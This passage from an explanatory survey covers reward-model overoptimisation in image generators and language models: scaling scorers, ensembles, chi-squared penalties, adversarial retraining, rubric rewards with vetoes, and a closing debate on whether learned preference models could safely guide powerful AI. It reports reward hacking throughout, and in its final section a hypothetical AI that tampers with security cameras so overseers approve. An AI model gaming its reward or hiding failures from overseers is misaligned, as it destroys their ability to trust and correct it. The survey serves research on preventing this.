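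However, a wide spread of scores among good outputs can do harm. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained video scorers on clips that people had marked as passing or failing. An ordinary scorer could give a few passing clips much higher scores than the others because of some misleading feature, and training then pushed the generator towards that feature. The researchers added pairs of passing clips labelled as ties, which drew the scores of good clips together. The scorer's accuracy rose only from 77.6 to 78.3 per cent, but the trained generator's score for depicting people correctly rose from 0.869 to 0.900. A different change, which narrowed the gap between passing and failing clips by about a fifth, lowered the generator's score to 0.883. The overall variance of a scorer's scores does not distinguish the spread among passing clips from the gap between passing and failing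 ones.

A direct test of Wu's claim would have people rate the pictures at several points during training. The table has only one result per scorer, so it cannot show whether quality had already peaked. Even the smallest scorer improved every generator, so the table shows no fall in quality that a larger scorer could have prevented. The evaluators also judged only how well the pictures matched the prompt, the same criterion the scorers' instruction gave, and Wu and colleagues leave aesthetic quality to future work. Their results are good evidence that training with larger scorers improves prompt following more, but they provide little evidence on whether generators can exploit those scorers.

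### Training on five million votes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena, reports a harder test. Arena is a company that ranks image generators by users' blind votes. The researchers trained a scorer on about 5 million of these votes, covering pictures from more than 100 generators. They built it on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. To make the scorer less sensitive to superficial features, they randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training pictures and added a little noise.

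They then trained FLUX.2 dev against this scorer alone and, in a separate run, against PickScore alone. PickScore is far smaller and was trained on about a tenth as many choices. They saved five versions of the generator in each run and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare their pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a split verdict counted as half a win. GPT-5.4 was a second judge. The table gives the win rate of the best saved version, where 50 per cent means no overall change.

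| Generator | Judge | Trained on the Arena scorer | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| FLUX.2 dev | GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| Ideogram 4 | GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 40.3% |

With the Arena scorer, FLUX.2 did not improve according to Gemini and clearly got worse according to GPT-5.4. Even these figures overstate how well it did, because they come from the best of five versions. FLUX.2 was overoptimised, since the scorer's ratings kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell.

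Ban and colleagues also had Gemini judge aesthetic quality and faithfulness to the prompt separately. The win rate for faithfulness was below 50 per cent with both scorers and fell further during training, while the win rate for aesthetics stayed at or above 50 per cent with the Arena scorer. The generator was adding generic decoration and leaving out details in the prompt. On 791 simpler prompts from another benchmark, a preference-only version of FLUX.2 won 52.7 per cent of the time, perhaps because those prompts contained fewer details to leave out.

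Ideogram 4 did much worse. Its training was not strictly preference-only, because the researchers had found that training could badly damage its lettering and so added a reward for correct text to every Ideogram run. Even so, the version trained on the Arena scorer lost nearly three in four comparisons. Ideogram started with a higher rating from Arena's users than FLUX.2 (1204 against 1133), so training may have had less room to improve it and more room to make it worse.

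The larger scorer did worse than PickScore in three of the four comparisons. Size may not be the cause, because the two scorers also have different base models and training data. One generator may also have moved further from its starting point than the other in the same number of steps. Whatever the cause, the runs are a counterexample to the idea that a large enough scorer can safely be the only reward.

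The base model, Qwen3.6-27B, could notice missing objects. In the same project, it answered yes-or-no questions, without preference training, about whether pictures contained what their prompts required. Training on votes did not make the scorer use this ability reliably. Similarly, HPSv3 lost some of its base model's visual understanding in tests by Su and colleagues. If a missing object seldom decides which picture wins, the scorer may learn little about missing objects even from millions of votes.

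### Why more votes can still help

More votes did help when the generator was also trained on other rewards. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 with each of four versions of their scorer, taken from different points in the scorer's training. Every run also used the same two additional rewards, one for including what the prompt requested and one for leaving out unwanted additions.

| Votes used to train the scorer | Generator's win rate |
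|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Two thirds of the improvement came from the first tenfold increase in votes. The margin of error on the last figure is about ±2.5 percentage points, so the second and third results are indistinguishable and the final increase could be partly chance, though the overall rise is too large to be explained by chance. The slowing improvement resembles the square-root-of-log growth that Aouad and colleagues found for text. The experiment supports collecting more data, but it didn't test the effect of a larger network because all four scorers had 27 billion parameters.

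A large network seems unable to make up for too few votes. When PickScore replaced the Arena scorer and the additional rewards stayed the same, the win rate was 58.1 per cent. This was higher than with the 27-billion-parameter scorer trained on 10,000 votes, but lower than with the same scorer trained on 100,000.

An example with made-up numbers shows how extra votes can be useless in one setting and valuable in another. Suppose training can change a generator's pictures in three ways, and quality is the sum of attractiveness and faithfulness. Two scorers rate the pictures, and both ignore faithfulness. The well-trained scorer measures attractiveness correctly, while the poorly trained one confuses lighting with focus.

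| Change | Attractiveness | Faithfulness | Quality | Well-trained scorer | Poorly trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lighting | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Softer focus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavy decoration | 3 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

When either scorer is used alone, the generator adds heavy decoration and quality falls by 1. If the developer adds a reward equal to faithfulness, the total reward for heavy decoration drops to −1 with either scorer. The generator then improves the lighting under the well-trained scorer, which raises quality by 2, and softens the focus under the poorly trained one, which raises it by only 1. A scorer trained on better data scores attractiveness more accurately, but this raises quality only when something else protects faithfulness.

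The same reasoning helps reconcile Ban's results with Wu's. Arena voters choose whichever picture they like better overall, whereas the instruction in RewardDance specifically covers objects, lettering, style and setting. Wu's scorers were therefore judging prompt following, which Ban's preference-only generators lost. If larger models judge prompt following more accurately, it should improve with scorer size, even though a large scorer of overall preference can still be exploited. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two projects also used different generators and training methods.

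Ban's results have two limits. First, they depend on model judges that disagree. Gemini rated the Arena scorer above PickScore for training FLUX.2, both alone and with the additional rewards. GPT-5.4 reversed the order in both cases, giving the combined training a win rate of 56.1 per cent with the Arena scorer and 61.1 per cent with PickScore. Arena's users voted only on generators trained with the combined rewards, so there are no human votes to check the judges against for preference-only training. Second, Ban and colleagues ran each training set-up with a single random seed, so their margins of error reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs. The firmest result is that preference-only training made Ideogram much worse, on which both judges agree.

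### Image editing and video

Most other tests of scorers at several sizes measure accuracy without training a generator to exploit the scorer's errors. Accuracy usually improves with size, but the gains tend to shrink. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports smooth, incremental gains on images and video. *MSRL* (2026) reports that, among models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones benefit more from training first on preferences between texts, which are easier to collect than visual preferences.

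Lian and colleagues tested video scorers with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters on clips from unfamiliar generators. Accuracy rose with size, from 77.7 to 81.4 to 81.7 per cent for malformed subjects and physically impossible events, and from 58.5 to 63.5 to 65.3 per cent for the match with the prompt. The average gap in score between good and bad clips narrowed slightly from 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that the largest model had too little training data for its size.

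The generation of the base model can matter more than its size. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested models that judge edited images and found that larger models generally did better within the same family. But Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters beat the older Gemma 3 with 27 billion and did about as well as Qwen3-VL with 32 billion.

A few researchers did train image generators or editors against models of different sizes. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, used vision-language models without any preference training. Their reward is the average log-probability that the model gives to each word, or part of a word, in the prompt after it has processed the picture:

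score = average of log P(next word of the prompt | picture, earlier words)

A picture that leaves out a requested red umbrella makes the words "red umbrella" less predictable and so scores lower. After training with a 32-billion-parameter model as the reward, the image generator Z-Image won 61.5 per cent of prompt-following comparisons with its original version and lost 34.7 per cent, a net gain of 26.8 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the net gain was 18.3 points. The judge was again a version of Gemini. The larger model had also written the detailed captions used as training prompts. If both runs used these captions, the smaller model may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers expected the reward to work best when the same model writes the captions and scores the pictures.

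For image editing, specialised training has mattered more than the scorer's size. Luo and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 70,000 edits scored by GPT-4.1, then compared it with untuned models as the reward for training an image editor. To make the tuned scorer more stable, they averaged four of its ratings.

| Reward | Accuracy on human-judged pairs | Editor's score after training |
|---|---|---|
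| No further training | – | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, untuned | 43.2% | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion, untuned | 62.1% | 6.42 |
| EditScore, 7 billion, tuned | 72.7% | 6.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 6.73 |

The untuned models improved with size, but the tuned model did better with about a tenth of the parameters. Averaging ratings was also a better use of computing power than adding parameters. The average of four ratings from the 7-billion-parameter scorer was 72.7 per cent accurate, compared with 70.3 per cent for a single rating from the tuned 72-billion-parameter version. Luo and colleagues did not train an editor against their larger tuned scorers, so their experiment didn't test whether those would be harder to exploit.

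*Trust Your Critic* (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. Training against a specialised 8-billion-parameter scorer raised the editor's scores on two benchmarks by 0.30 and 0.07 points. Training against an untuned general model with 32 billion parameters raised the first score by only 0.11 and lowered the second by 0.07. This larger model often failed to detect small unwanted changes to the picture and gave the edit a high score.

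## Which remedies work, and how well?

Several remedies delay overoptimisation or raise the quality a policy reaches first, but none has eliminated it in every test. Some limit how far the policy moves, and others make the scorer harder to exploit. Others add rewards for qualities the scorer misses, and this approach has the best support from human voters.

### Limiting optimisation

The easiest remedy is early stopping. The developer saves several versions of the policy during training and keeps the one that does best on a measure other than the reward. This avoids the decline after quality peaks but cannot raise the peak. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 dev on the Arena scorer alone, the best of five saved versions only matched the original generator, with Gemini as the judge.

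A KL penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao's experiments. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes limiting a different quantity, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = average of (new probability / original probability) − 1

The average is over the new policy's outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises extreme changes far less. The earlier policy that produced one-in-a-billion outputs one time in a hundred has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. A limit on χ² also limits the rise in any average score to at most the score's original standard deviation times √χ². A tight χ² limit therefore prevents a policy from exploiting rare, enormous errors, which a tight KL limit can still allow.

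Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for proxies that have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the original policy's outputs. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, if r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, and the proxy rises by 0.95 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. If the proxy rises by only 0.7, the bound is −0.17, so the true reward may have fallen slightly. A developer can estimate r by having people rate ordinary outputs, without knowing how the scorer behaves on unusual ones. But the bound may never rise above zero, and then the only safe choice is to leave the policy unchanged.

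The researchers tested the penalties on a language model, with a large reward model supplying the gold reward. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.37 for the original policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented the large drop, but the difference between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The researchers also used the gold reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer could not do. The χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, which makes it more practical when the gold reward is unavailable.

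Tasks with many steps need a different limit on how far the policy can change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the original policy at each step and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Limiting the change in individual decisions did not improve on the original policy's true reward of −72,600. Limiting the change in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there raised the true reward to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two limits are equivalent.

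### Using several scorers

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit all of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

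combined score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose the five models score a bad answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0, and all score a good answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher mean, 2.0, but its lowest score is 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for disagreement reduces its combined score to about 0. Both cautious methods therefore choose the good answer.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 44 million parameters. When ensembles picked the best of 12,500 answers, the gold reward was about 30 per cent higher than when single reward models did, on average. The advantage grew to about 75 per cent when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Both cautious methods prevented any fall in gold reward, but averaging the ensemble's scores did not when the labels were noisy.

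Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited real improvement. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, but going from four members to five helped little.

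Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models with different seeds. At a given size, the 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary answers, but they often ranked different answers first, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Given 16 answers, two models from different runs had different top choices more than half the time.

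An ensemble of reward models works better if its members come from different pretraining runs. In a best-of-n test on summaries, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat an ordinary one 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent with five models from one pretraining run and to 90 per cent with five from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, a language model not trained on these preferences detected more reward hacking than this judge did.

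Even the more varied ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote roughly 50 per cent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. A policy trained to summarise well doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source. One trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

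The members share such errors because they extrapolate from the same data. In the earlier saturation example, true quality was 2s − s², but the scorer had learned the line 1.5s. Suppose five scorers learn lines with slopes of 1.4, 1.45, 1.5, 1.55 and 1.6. The most garish picture, at s = 2, has a true quality of 0, but its scores range from 2.8 to 3.2, with a mean of 3. Their variance is only 0.02, so a penalty for disagreement hardly lowers the mean.

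*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the ideal policy for the reward that its members have in common. This is also the ideal policy for the gold reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but any bias they share carries over to the policy. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from error common to all members. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.6, and adding more members can't reduce it below 0.5.

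Ensembles also take more compute to run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less, in which one network has three output layers that each give a score. Gold reward rose and then fell as usual with a single reward model, and the three-output version reduced the fall. But the three outputs share nearly the whole network, so Eisenstein's results suggest they would also share many errors.

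Existing image-quality scorers have different base models and training data, so combining them gives more variety, but not enough to prevent common mistakes. For example, an average of PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor would have risen during Wang, Li and colleagues' HPSv2 training, even though that training made pictures follow their prompts less well.

### Using a scorer's confidence

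A developer can also test a scorer's confidence that a picture matches its prompt. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to study this, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), which has 550 prompts, each with 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Three people judged each of the 27,500 pictures, and by majority vote only 42 per cent matched their prompts.

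The prompts form three groups: 100 varied prompts from existing collections, 150 that ask for a specific number of objects, and 300 that ask for two different objects together. The table shows how often each scorer gave a picture that matched the prompt a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
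| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| TextNorm | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

TextNorm is the researchers' own method. It scores the picture against its real prompt and against several similar but incorrect prompts, then converts the results to a share:

TextNorm score = exp(s₀/τ) / [exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)]

Here s₀ is the score for the real prompt, the other scores are for the incorrect ones, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs" and the incorrect prompts are "three dogs" and "two cats". One picture scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 for the three prompts, and another scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the first picture's TextNorm score is 0.73 and the second's is 0.997. The second picture ranks higher despite its lower original score because it scores much higher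 for "two dogs" than for "three dogs", while the first picture's scores for those prompts are close.

A picture's general attractiveness raises all of these scores by about the same amount, so comparing them cancels its effect. Su and colleagues cancel it by training the scorer on pairs that share an image, whereas TextNorm needs no further training.

TextNorm's accuracy depends on the choice of incorrect prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote rules for the simple prompts and had a language model write alternatives for the others, based on mistakes that image generators often make. PickScore alone had an average accuracy of 76.4 per cent over the benchmark. Normalising its scores with the language model's prompts raised this to 78.0 per cent, while random prompts lowered it to 64.1 per cent. Adding ImageReward raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came after adding this second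 scorer, but the researchers did not report the two scorers' combined accuracy without TextNorm.

To test the method in training, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts and had people compare the results. When they trained the generator to imitate its own highest-scoring pictures, people said the TextNorm version matched the prompt better than the ImageReward or PickScore version about twice as often as they said the reverse. They rated its image quality about the same or slightly better.

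Reinforcement learning improved the match with the prompt even more but made the pictures look worse. The researchers suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on the judgements of annotators who had considered mainly that match. Another possible reason is that attractiveness cancels out in the formula, so the generator gains nothing by preserving it. The test was small, and its prompts came from the benchmark used for tuning, so the method might help less with unfamiliar prompts.

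Later work on language models casts doubt on penalising uncertainty throughout training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the correlation between gold reward and disagreement between two reward models. It was −0.05 for a policy's ordinary answers, so disagreement was almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones. It was −0.70 for answers written to cause strong disagreement. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding serious errors than for making small corrections to every score.

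### Training on failures

Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement this way in their method, Adv-RM. They train a second policy to look for answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. They keep the clearest cases and pair each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labelling the ordinary answer as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the search on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful examples.

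The search also worked on large public reward models. Human judges confirmed that it had found a bad answer with a high score in 100 per cent of sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79 per cent for a 340-billion-parameter model. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to text with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Few of the bad answers that scored highly on one model also scored highly on another.

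Policies trained with Adv-RM reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the policy's peak quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that quality fell much less after the peak, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 of the new pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The method also uses the second reward model, rather than a person, to label answers as bad, so it misses answers that both reward models overrate. New human labels could correct these errors, although Wolf and colleagues found that repeated relabelling still left some overoptimisation.

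### Combining different rewards

A scorer can also fail because the preference data contain little information about some quality, such as whether every requested object is present. Pref-GRPO's win rates make training less sensitive to tiny differences in score, but they cannot add information the judge lacks. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward adds some of this missing information by checking for malformed objects. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* develops this approach into a complete training recipe.

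To measure faithfulness to the prompt, Ban and colleagues used a language model to turn each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. During training, a vision-language model answers these questions for each picture, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. Some questions depend on others, so if there is no dog in the picture, for instance, a question about the dog's colour counts as "no".

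A generator can exploit a faithfulness reward too. One prompt required children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt. The researchers therefore added a second checklist to detect things in the picture that the user did not want.

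Penalising additions in every picture led the generator to remove harmless background detail for some prompts, leaving a flat white field. Ban and colleagues solved this by adding a gate. A language model classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist counts towards the reward only for strict prompts. A request for a spaceship with no background is strict, whereas "Cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator may add scenery. The researchers checked 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier about whether a prompt was strict 89.5 per cent of the time.

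Finally, they examined 205 failures of the best generator trained with these rewards and found two common faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each fault. The style detector compares the trained generator's picture with one from the original generator, because it is hard to tell from a single picture whether training has made the style more photographic.

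The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2 dev beat the original generator.

| Rewards | Arena scorer, judged by Gemini | Arena scorer, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Same, plus limits on additions for every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
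| Same, but limits only for strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Same, plus a bonus for avoiding the two faults | 52.6% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 41.1% |
| Veto instead of the bonus | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |

Using the faithfulness reward alone won only 36.6 per cent of comparisons judged by Gemini, because the pictures lost detail and style. The two rewards work better together because each preserves qualities the other does not measure. Adding more rewards does not guarantee success. An existing recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP with automatic checks of objects and lettering won only 29.0 per cent of the time.

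The table also shows that the same detectors can help or harm depending on how the reward uses them. With a veto, a detected fault cancels a positive preference reward but leaves a negative one unchanged. A picture without the fault gains nothing extra. The made-up example below compares the veto with a 1-point bonus for avoiding the fault.

| Picture | Preference reward | With bonus | With veto |
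|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, with garbled lettering | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Attractive, without the fault | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dull, without the fault | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Training makes pictures with above-average rewards more likely. With the bonus, the picture with garbled lettering is still above average, because its high preference score outweighs the missing bonus. With the veto, it falls below average, and training encourages only the attractive picture without the fault. A bonus also gives the generator a new target to exploit, because fooling the detector adds the bonus to its preference reward. With a veto, fooling the detector only preserves the preference reward it already had. Ban and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the veto.

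Using the detectors as a veto beat using them as a bonus with both scorers and both judges, but it did not clearly beat leaving them out. With the Arena scorer and Gemini as judge, the veto version won 63.5 per cent of comparisons and the version without detectors won 64.2 per cent. The veto version's wins came more often from clean lettering and faithfulness, and the other version's from composition and style. Averaging the two versions' trained weight changes produced a generator that won 66.0 per cent. With PickScore, the averaged generator won 62.6 per cent, clearly more than either of the versions it combined.

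Human voters on Arena's public leaderboard confirmed the overall improvement, raising FLUX.2 dev's rating from 1133 to 1202. With a 69-point gain, the new version should win about 60 per cent of direct comparisons with the old one. Each rating had a margin of error of about 14 points, too small to explain the gain. The version without detectors reached 1190, which accounts for most of the gain, so the votes do not establish a separate benefit from the veto and averaging. Ideogram 4, trained without detectors, gained about 20 points.

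These votes are stronger evidence than the verdicts of model judges. But Arena's users also supplied the votes that trained the Arena scorer, so the result may not carry over to people with different tastes. The recipe still needs early stopping, because Ban and colleagues kept the best of five saved versions from each run. The vetoes cover only the two faults the researchers had already seen, so longer training or a different generator could produce other faults that the detectors miss.

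### Scoring sets of images

To prevent the loss of variety that scoring pictures one at a time allows, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, reward a generator for producing a set of pictures that resembles a set of real photographs. Their measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and the spread of visual features in the two sets. Lower values are better. For a single feature, the distance is

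(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose brightness in real photographs averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A generator that always makes the same picture, with brightness 0.5, matches the average, but its distance is still 0.04 because its output has no variety. The full measure compares the average and spread of many features at once, as well as how the features vary together.

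Researchers normally calculate FID from about 50,000 pictures, which would be too slow to repeat throughout training and would give every picture the same reward. Li and colleagues instead keep a set of 5,000 generated pictures and replace 50 of them with new ones from the same categories. They then calculate FID for the whole set and give the 50 new pictures a shared reward, which is higher when FID is lower. Comparing many such groups shows which replacements helped. Every ten steps, they generate the whole set again so that it reflects the current generator. They report that calculating FID took only 8 per cent of the training time.

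On SiT, a generator that makes pictures of 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection, the method improved FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training against ImageReward instead worsened FID to 34.26 and produced pictures with strange rainbow patterns and much less variety. Part of this contrast comes from using FID as both the reward and the test. But other measures also improved, including one based on a different image network, which fell from 230 to 165. The results on variety were mixed. The share of real images closely matched by a generated one rose from 87.0 to 89.5 per cent, but recall, another measure of variety, fell from 0.753 to 0.726.

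Li and colleagues also used the reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of another generator, EDM2. They adjusted only eight numbers instead of the whole network, and the gains were smaller. FID improved from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size up.

Longer training still made the pictures worse. SiT's FID was best after 450 training steps and had worsened to 6.04 by step 500. With the shorter sampling process used during training, the best result came after only 100 training steps. The researchers think the generator was adapting too closely to that shorter process, rather than overfitting in general.

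A generator can match real photographs closely enough to have a low FID without making pictures that people prefer, and Li and colleagues did not have people rate the results. Their method also relies on fixed categories to keep the old and new pictures comparable. User-written prompts have no such categories, so a developer would first need a way to choose a representative set of pictures for them.

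## Could a learned model of human preferences safely guide a powerful AI?

A fixed model of human preferences probably could not safely guide a powerful AI that searches without limit for whatever the model scores highest. Limited optimisation and regular human correction would make a learned model much safer, but researchers disagree about whether such limits would hold for systems more capable than people. Optimists and pessimists both cite evidence from reward models and image generators.

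### The hopeful case

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. For example, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine learned every human value except a dislike of boredom, its ideal future might repeat one perfect moment forever.

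Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. On a website that shows computer-generated faces, almost none had odd anatomy, though Grace once saw one made of green goo. A person writing down human values might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. People's values also differ from one another, and an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than a future shaped by other people. The question is therefore how close learned values need to be to human ones. Grace expects more data to bring them closer, unless training produces a system that has quite different goals and hides them.

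*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, argues that safety methods should improve as developers apply more computing power to them. A commenter offers RLHF as an example, because proxy and gold reward diverged less with Gao's larger reward models. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* adds that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people could judge an AI slightly more capable than themselves and reward it correctly, and that AI could then help them align the next one.

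Gao's result only partly supports the commenter, because the comparison held the policy's size fixed while the reward model grew, whereas developers enlarge both. *The Sweet Lesson* also requires a method to be safe in its ideal limit, which RLHF may not be. With unlimited data, a reward model would predict exactly what people choose. If an AI tampered with a building's security cameras so that everything looked fine, people who saw only the camera pictures would approve, and a perfect predictor of their approval would give the tampering a high score.

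Barnett's argument holds only if both people and the learned model judge well. People can easily spot a person with three arms, but HPSv2 did no better than chance at telling malformed pictures from clean ones. People are also much better at recognising faces than good plans, especially plans whose effects take years to appear.

### Which errors are small enough?

Grace is right that some imperfect values are safe to optimise. Suppose the learned value of every possible outcome is within ε of its true value. If a machine chooses the outcome with the highest learned value, that outcome's true value is at most 2ε below the best available, however hard the machine searches. This is because the learned value can be at most ε too high for the chosen outcome and at most ε too low for the best one.

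Reward models aren't guaranteed to have only small errors, because they can be badly wrong on a few strange outputs. Grace's critics accept that small errors everywhere would be harmless, but they worry about a model that is right in almost every case and completely wrong about the tampered cameras.

### Sampling and search

The critics make a similar objection to the example of faces. A face generator produces typical faces because it samples from the distribution it has learned. A machine that optimises a score instead searches for the picture that a face detector rates highest, and with current detectors that picture is not a face.

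Even an accurate probability model can produce untypical results when someone searches for its most probable output instead of sampling from it. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that sampling will practically always give one of those. Similarly, the most probable essay under a language model may be one word repeated over and over.

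Defenders of the analogy answer that modern generators do not search in this way. Training a diffusion model with more computing power makes its faces more realistic, rather than pushing them to some extreme of "faceness". In the same way, a planning system could sample plans that a competent person might write.

Stable Diffusion usually draws recognisable, varied pictures, but after long training against a scorer it can produce oversaturated or nearly identical ones. Searching for images with higher scores can also cause failures, even when the generator's weights stay fixed. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted only the starting noise to raise a scorer's rating, some clothed people in the images became nude.

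Most uses of a reward model lie between sampling and search. Under a heavy KL penalty, the policy samples almost as before, and as the penalty gets lighter, it moves closer to searching for the highest score. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a policy can be as selective as a filter that keeps one output in 22,000. Stiennon's most heavily optimised policy reached 250 nats, where the equivalent filter would keep fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁸, although some of that divergence may have been drift unrelated to the score.

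Asking a generator for a high-scoring plan still involves search. Sampling only from the plans that a scorer ranks in the top thousandth takes 6.9 nats of selection, exactly as much as generating plans and discarding the other 999 in every thousand. More unusual results require more search, so imitation and mild selection are close to sampling, whereas long reinforcement learning with a weak penalty is close to search.

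A central disagreement is over how much search a useful AI needs. Grace expects strong demand for systems that pursue goals without taking every opportunity to advance them. An AI that runs a supermarket chain could forecast sales and plan strategy much as a manager does, and its owners would have little reason to want one that found stranger and more harmful ways to make a profit. The critics reply that people will also want results that nobody has yet achieved, such as an end to all disease. An AI would have no human examples of such results to sample from, so it would have to find new methods, some of which could be dangerous.

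### Exploiting the overseer

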